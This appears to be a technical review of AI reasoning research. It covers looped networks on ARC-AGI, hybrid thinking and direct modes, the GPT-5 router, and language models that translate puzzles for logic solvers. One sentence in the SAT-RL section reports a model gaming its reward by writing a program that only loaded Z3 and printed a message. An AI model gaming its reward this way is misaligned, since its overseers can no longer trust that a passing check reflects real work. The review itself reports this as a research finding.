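Running the same layers repeatedly helps a network learn. Gao and colleagues compared a four-layer transformer that ran eight times with an ordinary transformer of 32 different layers, which does about the same amount of computation. The looped network solved 40.0% of ARC-AGI-1 and the ordinary one 23.75%, although the looped network had only an eighth as many weights.

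Repetition may add very little after training. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined the version of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify the model's score, converting its state into an answer after each recursion step.

| Recursion steps | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.25% |
| 2 | 40.38% |
| 3 | 40.13% |
| 4 | 40.50% |

The first step produced 94% of the final score, and steps beyond the fourth did not change it. Voting across altered copies of each task helped more than extra steps. In the standard test, TRM solves 1,000 copies with the grids rotated or the colours swapped, then takes the most common answer, which raised the score from 29.25% to 40.00%. Giving the model the wrong task label reduced the score to zero, so TRM has the same limitation that the auditors found in HRM.

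This finding comes from one model on one benchmark, and Sudoku gives the opposite result. STRM solved 85.1% of Sudoku-Extreme with 8 rounds, 91.2% with the 16 used in training and 96.7% with 64. Wang and colleagues had noticed the same contrast in HRM, and suggested that ARC-AGI tasks need only a few transformations while Sudoku needs a long search. On ARC-AGI, then, the loop seems mainly to train the model to give a better quick answer. This resembles the language models that learned with practice to answer without writing out their steps.

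### Where ARC-AGI scores stand

The small models have continued to improve. A model by Shakhvalieva and colleagues with 13.6 million weights reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and STRM reached 50.0%. On ARC-AGI-2, these two models scored 11.7% and 8.3%, behind URM's 16.0%. All of these scores are on public tasks.

Larger systems were well ahead on ARC-AGI-2 by January 2026, when Chollet and colleagues published their report. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24% on private tasks, at 20 cents per task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, at 81 cents per task. The company Poetiq then added another outer loop, a program that makes Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers in response to feedback. This raised the score to 54% and the cost to 31 dollars per task, without any change to the model's weights. Leading language models have improved greatly since the report, so these scores are best read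 as a minimum.

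## Training comparisons: one model with two modes or two separate models

The small puzzle networks did about as well with one set of weights as with two. Companies that build language models face a similar choice on a far larger scale. Most questions need only a quick reply, but some need a long chain of thought. A company can train one model to do both, or train two and send each question to one of them. OpenAI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have each tried both designs. Their products changed in many ways at once, so training experiments that hold more conditions fixed are better evidence about the design.

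### How one model learns two modes

Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of open models, in April 2025. Its models can either think first or answer directly, and the user chooses with a control token, which is a tag in the prompt. As Wang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers usually create such a "hybrid" model by fine-tuning it on two kinds of example. Both kinds contain a question, a tag and a response, and the response begins with a marked-off block for reasoning. In a thinking example, the block contains a long chain of thought. In a direct example, the block is empty and a short solution follows it. Training adjusts a single set of weights to reduce this quantity over all the examples:

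loss = −Σ log P(next token | question, tag, response so far)

The sum covers every token of the response. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens in the examples, so the model learns to follow one tag with long reasoning and the other with an empty block and a short solution.

However, the tag is only input, so it changes which tokens are likely but doesn't disable any part of the network. After an empty block, the model can still reason at length in its answer.

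The direct examples are typically worked solutions of a few hundred tokens. The model still writes intermediate steps and can read them back, so the choice is between a short chain of thought and a long one.

The order of training can vary too. Alibaba first trained Qwen3 to reason, then trained it on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, a stage the company calls "thinking mode fusion".

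### Qwen splits its models and DeepSeek merges

In July 2025, the Qwen team dropped the combined design and began releasing separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" models, saying that training them separately would give the best quality. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the new Instruct models on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems from 2024. The table compares that model with the earlier hybrid of the same size.

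| | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B hybrid, thinking | 61.7% | 11,596 |
| Qwen3-4B hybrid, direct | 20.7% | 4,636 |
| Separate Instruct model | 63.3% | 9,932 |

The Instruct model has no thinking mode, but on these problems it reasons for almost as long as the hybrid's thinking mode and scores about the same. Adding the hybrid's "no thinking" tag to the prompt shortened the Instruct model's answers only to 7,950 tokens. Its answers to easier science and mathematics questions average about 300 tokens, so it adjusts the length of its reasoning without a tag. It scored much better than the hybrid's direct mode, but mostly because it reasoned at length instead of answering directly. The scores don't show how much splitting the modes into two models helped, because the two models also had different training.

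DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction. It first released R1 as a separate reasoning model, then combined both modes in V3.1 in August 2025.

### Three models from one starting point

Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 80,000 mathematics examples, to isolate the effect of combining the modes. One version was trained only on long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, another only on short solutions, and the hybrid on a mixture of the two in a ratio of five to four. The researchers then measured accuracy and response length, and counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively".

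| Test | Mode | Model | Correct | Average tokens | Reflection words, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Thinking | Think-only | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| MATH-500 | Thinking | Hybrid | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| MATH-500 | Direct | Direct-only | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | Direct | Hybrid | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| AIME24 | Thinking | Think-only | 33.3% | 12,325 | 14,460 |
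| AIME24 | Thinking | Hybrid | 29.3% | 12,615 | 15,217 |
| AIME24 | Direct | Direct-only | 2.3% | 583 | 0 |
| AIME24 | Direct | Hybrid | 5.0% | 854 | 1 |

Combining the modes did little or no harm to performance in thinking mode. The gap on AIME24 is about one problem in 30, and the hybrid was trained on only about 44,000 thinking examples, compared with 80,000 for the think-only model.

Direct answers changed much more. On MATH-500, the hybrid's direct answers were seven times as long as those of the direct-only model and 24 percentage points more accurate. They also contained 61% as many reflection words as the hybrid's thinking answers. Wang and colleagues describe this as reasoning leaking into the direct mode.

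The leak almost disappeared on AIME24, though those problems are harder and would seem to call for more reasoning. In another comparison in the same study, a hybrid that also trained on 80,000 mixed examples produced 5,917 reflection words in its direct answers to MATH-500, less than a tenth as many, and got 63% right. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

Thinking behaviour also leaks into the non-thinking mode of released models. In that mode, Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens per problem on AIME24, compared with 1,729 for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. At least one of the prompts asked the model to reason step by step, which may have encouraged some of this behaviour, but the older model never wrote a reflection word on these tests.

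Wang and colleagues found several ways to reduce the leak. Direct answers became shorter when the model trained on more examples, a larger share of them were direct, and the two kinds of example used different questions. Training on reasoning first and then on the mixture, as Alibaba had done with Qwen3, also helped. With 20,000 examples, this order cut direct answers on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns better if it doesn't have to learn how to reason and when to reason at the same time, but they did not test that explanation.

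The final recipe used 140,000 examples in this order. On MATH-500, it nearly halved the length of direct answers, from 1,086 tokens to 586, and kept accuracy at about 63%. On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, length also fell by about half, but accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 60.6%. Much of the first hybrid's success on those questions had apparently come from reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly.

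### Separate weights inside one model

If the leak arises because both modes use the same weights, then giving each mode some weights of its own should reduce it. The same group tried this in April 2026 with Path-Lock Expert. They duplicated only the feed-forward blocks, so the two modes still share the attention heads and everything else. Every layer has one copy of its block for thinking and one for direct answers, and the tag in the prompt selects the copy:

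new state = state + F_mode(state)

The state is the list of numbers at one position after the attention heads have updated it, and F_mode is either F_think or F_direct. The network also rescales the state before it enters the block. The last tag in the prompt determines which of the two every layer uses for the whole response, so the model has no learned gate for choosing between them.

The two copies, F_think and F_direct, start out identical. During training, every example updates the shared parts of the network, but only thinking examples update F_think and only direct examples update F_direct. The resulting model has about 1.67 times as many weights as the original, while two separate models would have twice as many. Each response uses only one copy, so the computation per token stays the same.

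Wang and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary hybrid trained with the recipe from their earlier study. Both models started from the separate Qwen3-4B Instruct model and trained on the same 54,000 examples, half of them with direct answers. A larger Qwen model wrote the direct answers, and the researchers kept only those that were correct, reasonably short and free of reflection words. The table shows the results in direct mode. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

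| Direct mode | Ordinary hybrid | Tokens | Path-Lock | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 35.3% | 8,665 | 44.7% | 4,101 |
| MATH-500 | 83.3% | 1,040 | 82.4% | 702 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.0% | 2,514 | 45.9% | 736 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.7% | 264 | 86.6% | 180 |

Separate blocks made direct answers shorter on all four tests. Accuracy changed noticeably only on AIME24, where it rose by about three problems in 30. Reflection words on that test fell from 6 per answer to about one for every three answers. Separating the blocks made little difference to thinking accuracy on AIME24, which was 61.3% for Path-Lock and 60.0% for the ordinary hybrid. An answer of 4,101 tokens is still much longer than a direct answer should be. The researchers suspect that some of the habit of reasoning may lie in the shared attention heads, because models that reasoned more before this training also reasoned more in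 their direct answers after it.

The study reports much larger gains for a version built on Qwen2.5-7B, including a rise from 3.3% to 26.0% on AIME24, but this comparison is less reliable because the models probably did not train on the same examples. The scores on the two mathematics tests closely match those of a version trained on one dataset, the scores on the two science tests match those of a version trained on another, and two of the baseline's scores are identical to scores in the group's earlier study. A comparison using Llama 3.1 8B and equal amounts of data is more informative. On MATH-500, Path-Lock's direct answers were right 56.0% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the ordinary hybrid. With thinking, Path-Lock scored 66.4% and the hybrid 68.6%.

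The researchers also compared Path-Lock with two completely separate models, all trained from the same basic version of Qwen3-4B on matched data.

| | MATH-500 | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thinking model | 80.5% | 22.0% | 30.3% |
| Path-Lock, thinking | 82.4% | 21.3% | 34.0% |
| Separate direct model | 64.3% | 4.7% | 31.0% |
| Path-Lock, direct | 64.5% | 3.3% | 34.0% |

Two full models had no clear advantage over one model with shared attention heads. The comparison didn't include an ordinary hybrid trained from the same starting point, so it doesn't show that the duplicate blocks were necessary. The study also didn't test an ordinary hybrid with 1.67 times as many weights. Path-Lock uses no more weights per answer than before, but having more weights to train could still have helped.

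The examples used to train the direct mode can matter more than the architecture. The researchers had a stronger model condense each chain of thought into a brief answer, then retrained Path-Lock on those answers. Direct accuracy fell from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME24 and from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH-500. They take this as evidence that Path-Lock's advantage did not come from imitating a better model's style. The drop also suggests that a good direct mode needs enough worked steps in its training answers.

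These experiments measure accuracy and output length on standard tests. They don't show whether either design handles reworded questions better or gives more accurate confidence estimates.

### How the mixture affects each mode

A model that learns two modes might also lose some skill in one as it practises the other. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) measured this trade-off in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference. They further trained Qwen3-4B on 1,500 hard problems with long solutions, and varied the number of school problems with short solutions from 375 to 6,000. The model saw the long solutions first, the short ones first, or the two kinds interleaved.

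Thinking accuracy, averaged across the three orders, fell from 22.4% with four thinking examples for every direct one to 19.9% with four direct examples for every thinking one. Direct accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 70.1% with the same change. Across all combinations of ratio and order, settings that did better in one mode tended to do worse in the other (correlation −0.58).

The competition between the modes seems real but weak. The difference in thinking accuracy is about nine of the 375 test questions, and the lowest average, 18.9%, came at a ratio of one to two rather than at the most extreme ratio. The number of thinking examples stayed fixed, so adding direct examples changed both the ratio and the total amount of training. Training order made even less difference. Interleaving had the highest average in direct mode and tied for the highest in thinking mode, but the orders differed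 by less than one percentage point.

These results are compatible with the group's finding that training on reasoning first reduces leakage. That finding was about length, whereas Cao and colleagues mainly compared accuracy and started from a model that already had both modes. Their length results agree with the group's, since direct answers were about 28% shorter with the largest number of direct examples than with the smallest.

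### GPT-5 and its router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with two main models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a "router" that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the answer needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on how often people switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct. Only the last signal directly measures reliability, since people can prefer a pleasant wrong answer. OpenAI already planned to combine the two models into one.

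Users complained within days. Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many were upset at losing older models, which some had treated as therapists or friends. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Goldman also quotes a software company founder who found that the router felt like magic when it worked and broken when it didn't. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but could not confirm this.

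In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router, which switched models automatically, for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. They got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected thinking themselves. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. OpenAI made the change to maximise choice, according to its release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router.

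This is good evidence that a gate can greatly change how often people use slow reasoning, and that many people dislike waiting, but poor evidence about whether two models are less reliable than one. People complained about both bad routing and the loss of familiar models, and daily use can fall because answers are slower, even if they are better. A badly chosen effort level would also frustrate people with a single model. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to keep the gate the same, replace the two models with a hybrid, and compare how often each system was right.

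### One model with an effort setting

In August 2026, OpenAI carried out much of its plan to merge the models. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model would give Plus and Pro subscribers both quick answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider to set the amount of thinking. OpenAI wanted the tone to stay the same when users asked for more thinking. It also reported that, on a set of financial, medical and legal questions, responses with a factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Because GPT-5.5 Instant is an older model, the improvement may have nothing to do with merging the modes.

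By December 2026, ChatGPT had only partly merged fast and slow reasoning into one model. It offered five levels of effort. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6.2 provided the first four, from Instant to Extra High, where it was available. The fifth, Pro, used a separate, stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, for the most demanding work. Free users had a smaller model, Luna, with a Think button for harder questions.

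Users now make most of the decisions the router used to make. On the Plus and Pro plans, Instant no longer switches to a higher thinking level by itself, and OpenAI warns that typing "think harder" won't change the level either. Business customers can still let ChatGPT add thinking automatically. How well a gate can choose between two models, or between two settings of one model, is a separate research question.

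Software developers can choose both a model and an effort level, which usually runs from "low" to "max". Some models also have a "none" setting, which turns reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, lists four main options:

| Model | Intended use | "None" setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | The most demanding work | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Complex work at lower cost | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Fast work, including with images | Yes |
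| GPT-6 Luna | Large numbers of focused tasks | Yes |

The previous generation, GPT-5.6, supported the effort level "none", so OpenAI has removed the direct mode from its strongest models but kept it in cheaper ones. Developers can also change the effort level during a conversation, raising it for difficult steps and lowering it for routine ones.

A single reply can now also combine the two modes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 state that GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking, then add what it finds.

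## Benchmark comparisons: language models that hand problems to a logic solver

Hybrid models and routers change how long a trained network reasons, or which network does the reasoning. Another option is to hand the reasoning to a solver, an exact program outside the network. This has greatly raised scores on large logic puzzles but lowered them on questions that depend on common sense.

### From clues to constraints

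In most of these systems, a language model translates the problem into a formal language, such as Prolog or Python with a constraint-solving library, and a solver derives the answer. If the translation won't run, the system sends the error message back to the model, which tries again.

The method dates from 2022 and 2023. In program-aided prompting, a model wrote a Python program for a mathematics problem, and an interpreter ran the program to do the arithmetic. LINC translated premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and a theorem prover decided whether the conclusion followed. Logic-LM could use several kinds of solver, and it sent error messages back to the model so that the model could correct its translation.

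Zebra puzzles suit this method well. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) includes this one in its prompts as a worked example. Three houses are numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Arnold, Peter and Eric each live in a different house, and each has a different lunch (spaghetti, grilled cheese or pizza) and a different favourite colour (yellow, white or red). In the translation, each name, lunch and colour stands for a house number.

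| Clue | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 1. The person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow | abs(red − yellow) = 1 |
| 2. The spaghetti eater likes yellow | spaghetti = yellow |
| 3. The pizza eater lives next to the person who likes red | abs(pizza − red) = 1 |
| 4. Peter lives directly left of the spaghetti eater | Peter = spaghetti − 1 |
| 5. The spaghetti eater is Eric | spaghetti = Eric |

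The translation also needs a rule that no two people share a house, and the same rule for lunches and for colours. Each of the three sets can go in 3! = 6 orders, so there are 6³ = 216 possible arrangements. A solver can avoid trying them all by guessing one value, following the consequences, and backtracking (withdrawing the guess) when it reaches a contradiction:

- Suppose Eric is in house 1. Clues 4 and 5 put Peter in house 0, which doesn't exist.
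- Suppose Eric is in house 2. Spaghetti and yellow are then in house 2 as well, so red is in house 1 or 3. Either way, the only neighbour is house 2, so the pizza has to be there, but the spaghetti already is.
- Suppose Eric is in house 3, with spaghetti and yellow. Peter is in house 2 and Arnold in house 1. Red must be in house 2, so the pizza is in house 1. That leaves grilled cheese for Peter and white for Arnold, and every clue holds.

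### Where a solver helped GPT-4o

ZebraLogic, a benchmark by Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), has 1,000 such puzzles with two to six houses and two to six features, such as name or lunch. A puzzle with N houses and M features has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the largest puzzles.

He and Wang tested GPT-4o on ZebraLogic and four other sets of problems. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. GSM-Reversed problems give the answer and ask for one of the original numbers, and GSM-Hard replaces a number with a much larger one. EntailmentBank contains science questions whose answers should follow from a list of facts. GPT-4o either reasoned in a chain of thought or wrote a program for a solver, with up to ten attempts if the program had a syntax error. The solver results below are for programs written in Python, except on EntailmentBank, where they were written in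 Prolog.

| GPT-4o | Chain of thought | Solver, no worked example | Solver, worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, easy | 77.9% | 69.7% | 96.4% |
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9% | 26.5% | 62.1% |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% | Not tested |

On the hard puzzles, the solver alone added about 18 points and the worked example another 36. The example copied each clue into the program as a comment and put its constraint underneath, so that the model would translate one sentence at a time. Without it, GPT-4o tended to do part of the reasoning itself. In one GSM-Reversed problem, Samantha has 25 dollars more than Carmen, Daisy has 50 more than Samantha, and together they have 400. GPT-4o wrote a program that computed Carmen's share as (400 − (25 + 50)) / 3. This formula left out Samantha's extra 25 dollars from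 Daisy's share, and Prolog could not correct the error. With the example, GPT-4o wrote one equation per sentence and left the algebra to the solver, which computed Carmen's share correctly as 100 dollars.

Solvers also helped a much weaker model. CodeLlama-13B, with Python and a worked example, solved 20.0% of the hard puzzles, more than twice as many as GPT-4o solved with a chain of thought. GPT-4o's written reasoning on these puzzles often contained bad deductions. For example, it ruled out house 3 for Peter because the science-fiction reader lived there, although Peter could have been that reader.

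The solver versions still got worse as the puzzles grew. GPT-4o with Python solved every puzzle with two houses and two features but only 12.5% of those with six of each. This is probably because larger puzzles have more clues to translate, so translation errors accumulate just as reasoning errors do. If a model had an independent 5% chance of mistranslating each clue, it would translate every clue correctly 60% of the time with 10 clues and 36% of the time with 20. Prolog also ran out of memory on eight of the 25 puzzle sizes and scored zero on them.

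### Premises that never reach the solver

EntailmentBank shows the opposite result. One of its questions asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years, and supplies 25 facts, including "stars are located light years apart from each other". With a chain of thought, GPT-4o answered "the distance between stars". This answer relies on an obvious premise missing from the supplied facts, that light-years are a good unit for the distance between things that are light-years apart.

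In the Prolog version, GPT-4o turned the sentence about stars into a formal fact but wrote no rule that used it. Its rule for the final answer looked for a measure of how far an object moves, so Prolog can only return that distance, not the distance between stars. A chain of thought can add a missing premise as needed, whereas a solver has only the statements the model has already written.

He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem needs a large search but little unstated knowledge. The solver version had no worked example on EntailmentBank, so the size of the gap there is less certain than its direction. On the hard zebra puzzles, adding an example raised the Prolog score from 15.0% to 44.0%. A model could also write common-sense premises into the program, but the answer would then depend on which ones the model added.

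Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, found a similar contrast with a system that chooses among four solvers. On ProofWriter, whose problems consist of explicit facts and rules, GPT-4o scored 94.7% with solvers, compared with at most 60.3% without them. On FOLIO, which needs first-order logic, the solver version scored 69.1%. GPT-4o answering directly scored 63.7%, or 76.0% when the prompt named the type of reasoning required. The researchers attribute the weaker solver result to the difficulty of writing first-order logic.

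When a small model translates problems for a logic solver, its translation errors can outweigh the solver's benefit. Across five sets of problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 48.7% right by answering directly but only 8.0% with solvers, mostly because the programs it wrote for them had invalid syntax. Training it on 5,000 translations by GPT-4o raised the solver score to 41.0%, still below the score for direct answers.

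### Do reasoning models still need a solver?

He and Wang tested no reasoning models, although their paper appeared in December 2025, more than a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Lin and colleagues had already reported that, without a solver, o1 solved 81.0% of ZebraLogic and DeepSeek R1 solved 78.7%. GPT-4o with Python and a worked example averaged 71.7%. A long chain of thought had therefore helped more on these puzzles than adding a solver to an ordinary model.

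Newer solver systems have moved ahead again. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) reached 97.9% on ZebraLogic with Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion weights. The best score on the public leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, by o3-mini at high effort. But o3-mini dates from January 2025, so the leaderboard gives little idea of what the latest models could do.

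The solver handles exact cover problems. Given a list of items and a list of options that each cover some of them, it chooses options so that exactly one chosen option covers each item. For the items a to g, for example, the options {c, e}, {a, d, f} and {b, g} form an exact cover. Zebra puzzles fit this format because each house needs exactly one name, one lunch and so on. The language model translates each clue by calling a ready-made function for that kind of clue, so it doesn't have to write a program from scratch.

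Skaisgiris and colleagues also made ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 larger puzzles with up to eight houses and ten features, and ran the same models with and without the solver. Without the solver, the models could write at most 4,096 tokens on ZebraLogic and 30,720 on ZebraExtreme.

| Model | ZebraLogic, alone | ZebraLogic, with solver | ZebraExtreme, alone | ZebraExtreme, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
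| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 70.9% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.5% | 39.4% | 1.3% | 60.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.9% | 84.7% | 0% | 84.8% |

The ZebraLogic figures understate how well reasoning models can do. With the solver, Qwen3-30B Thinking did better on the larger puzzles than on the smaller ones, which makes sense only if the shorter token limit was cutting off its work. The ZebraExtreme figures for gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, are better evidence. Without the solver, it used all 30,720 tokens on every puzzle and never gave an answer. Translating clues takes far fewer tokens than writing out a search through the possible arrangements, so the solver made a large difference at that limit. A stronger model with a higher token limit might need the solver less.

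Other puzzles still give reasoning models trouble. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), o3-mini solved only about 42% of puzzles with four houses and five features when each included five irrelevant clues. On the harder grid puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 82 of 300 in one of the two test set-ups. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, solved 18, so such scores go out of date quickly. Neither result shows how much a solver would have helped.

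A solver can also improve a model without being used when the model answers. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the solver Z3 only during training, to check each step of a model's reasoning. A step earned a reward if it followed from the clues and wasn't already implied by earlier steps. Z3 tests whether a step follows by assuming that the clues are true and the step is false, then looking for a contradiction. This training raised Qwen3-8B's score on ZebraLogic from about 50% to 77.9%. Rewarding only correct final answers raised it to 70.9%, so the solver's checks account for about 7 points of the gain.

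Logic-LM scored 22.9% with the same model. Skaisgiris and colleagues wrote a special prompt for zebra puzzles, and in their tests Logic-LM scored 83.0% with Qwen3-30B Instruct. A low score for a solver system may therefore be due to a poor translation prompt or a weak translator, so it is poor evidence against solvers in general.

### What a sound solver guarantees

A solver is sound if every answer it derives follows from the statements it received. This is a guarantee about the translation, and it carries over to the original problem only if the translation is faithful. Here are four translations of clue 4 in the three-house puzzle, "Peter lives directly left of the spaghetti eater":

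| Translation | Meaning | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| Peter = spaghetti − 1 | Directly left | One solution, correct |
| Peter = spaghetti | Same house | No solution |
| Peter < spaghetti | Anywhere to the left | Two solutions |
| Peter = spaghetti + 1 | Directly right | One solution, wrong |

All four run without an error message, so a system that retries only after syntax errors would accept any of them. This may be why retries helped GPT-4o so little in He and Wang's study. On 160 medium-sized puzzles, with Python and a worked example, it scored 84% whether it had one attempt or ten.

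Because a zebra puzzle has exactly one solution, Skaisgiris and colleagues catch more mistakes by counting the solutions the solver finds. The system tells the model that its constraints are too strict if there are none and too loose if there are several. With this feedback, gpt-oss-20b's score on ZebraLogic rose from 69.4% to 84.7%. Some of the gain may come from replacing answers cut short by the token limit, because the system also asks again when translations are missing. Devstral scored 97.9% with or without feedback. Counting solutions cannot catch the last translation in the table, because it also gives exactly one solution, a mirror image of the right answer.

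Many problems also aren't guaranteed to have exactly one solution. If someone asks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, "no" may be the correct answer, but the solver also returns "no" when a faulty translation introduces a contradiction.

Stronger models make more of the errors that are hard to detect. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 and the smaller models failed mainly by writing invalid programs, while GPT-4o failed mainly by writing programs that ran but had the wrong meaning, or by misreading the solver's output.

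Translation can also fail when the wording changes. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system in which two very small language models work together and use the solver Z3. When its training left out clues worded like those in ZebraLogic, the system solved 81.1% of puzzles like the ones it had trained on but only 10.3% of ZebraLogic, although Z3 was equally exact on both. ZebraLogic is an easy test of translation, because a program wrote its clues from templates for fewer than ten clue types.

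### Training a model to translate faithfully

In October 2026, Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained models to use solvers and rewarded them for faithful translations. They used SAT-Bench, whose puzzles start as logical formulas that a language model turns into stories. One story is about experiments by three scientists. Let a, b and c mean that one particular experiment by Anna, Ben or Clara succeeded. The question is whether these four conditions can all be true:

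c or not a

c or not b

not c or not b

c or b

They can. The second and third conditions together rule out b, the fourth then requires c, and c makes the first true.

Each story has a known formula behind it, so a program can compare the model's translation with that formula. It uses Z3 to search for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. In the example, the model's translation left out the first condition and still passed, because the other three imply it.

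The training had two stages. The models first imitated 1,260 solved problems with correct solver programs. They then practised on 1,575 SAT-Bench puzzles with reinforcement learning, and the reward was the sum of four parts:

| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Answer in a readable format | 0.1 |
| Final answer | 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", slightly below −1 if wrong |
| Program runs and uses the required solver | 0.1 |
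| Translation equivalent to the true formula | 1 |

A random guess at a yes-or-no question has a slightly negative expected reward, so the model does better to say it doesn't know than to guess. Sun and Meel randomly chose which of five solvers the model had to use for each puzzle, so that it wouldn't rely on just one.

On 525 new SAT-Bench puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B scored 97.2% after this training. It scored 83.5% after training that let it run programs but gave no reward for using a solver or translating faithfully. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored 92.0%. The untrained Qwen model scored 14.1%, but mainly because it rarely put its answer in the required format.

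Sun and Meel then removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Correct answers | Equivalent translations |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAT-RL | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| No random choice of solver | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| No reward for equivalence | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| No imitation stage | 54.9% | 48.1% |

The imitation stage mattered most. Without the reward for equivalence, the model sometimes earned the reward for a working program by writing one that only loaded Z3 and printed a message. Without the random choice of solver, it used Z3 for over 99% of its calls. This did not affect accuracy on SAT-Bench but lowered it from 59.9% to 52.7% on Enigmata, a collection of other puzzles.

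Accuracy was higher than the rate of equivalent translations in every version. Without the reward for equivalence, the model answered 91.2% of the puzzles correctly but translated only 80.6% equivalently. If an equivalent translation always led to the right answer, the model also got 10.6% of the puzzles right despite a bad translation. That is about 55% of the 19.4% it translated badly, close to what guessing between yes and no would give. Accuracy alone would not show this, and such a system would do worse on questions with more possible answers.

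The experiment doesn't show that the solver is necessary, because Sun and Meel didn't train a version without any tools. The two general models also scored higher overall on Enigmata, with 72.5% for Sonnet 5 and 70.9% for Luna. SAT-RL did better than both on code-breaking and logic puzzles, but much worse on grid puzzles such as Sudoku, scoring 53.4% against 86.1% for Sonnet 5. Solvers handle Sudoku easily, so this suggests that the 9-billion-weight model often failed to write the rules down correctly.

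The model can repair some failures. In one Enigmata puzzle, it had to place a star in every row and column of a grid so that no two stars touched. Its first program required a star in each row but allowed no star in any cell, so the solver reported that the puzzle was unsolvable. The model took it as given that a solution existed, so it attributed the result to an error in its translation. It wrongly identified the rule about touching stars as the source of the error, but it also rewrote the rule for rows and columns, and the second program worked.

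Outside such benchmarks, faithful translation is harder to reward. Sun and Meel could check equivalence because every SAT-Bench story began as a formula. A contract or a school timetable has no original formula to compare with, so someone has to judge whether the translation means the same thing as the text.

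## Planning experiments: a model proposes and an exact program checks

A language model can propose an answer for an exact program to accept or reject, instead of only translating the problem for a solver to answer. Researchers have tested this arrangement most thoroughly on planning problems, where the answer is a list of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal.

### GPT-3 with a record of the facts

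Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) built an early version that wrote stories and was explicitly based on dual-process theory. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* started from the observation that GPT-3 answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, and "20 cents" when they raised the total to 1.20 dollars. They treated GPT-3 as System 1 and added a small symbolic program as System 2.

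The stories imitated bAbI, a set of simple texts about people who carry objects between rooms. The system added one sentence at a time:

1. GPT-3 proposes a sentence, such as "Mary dropped the apple there."
2. GPT-3, with a different prompt, turns the sentence into a command: drop(Mary, apple).
3. The program compares the command with its record of where everyone and everything is. If Daniel has the apple, Mary can't drop it, so the program rejects the sentence and GPT-3 proposes another.
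4. Once the program accepts a sentence, it updates its record.

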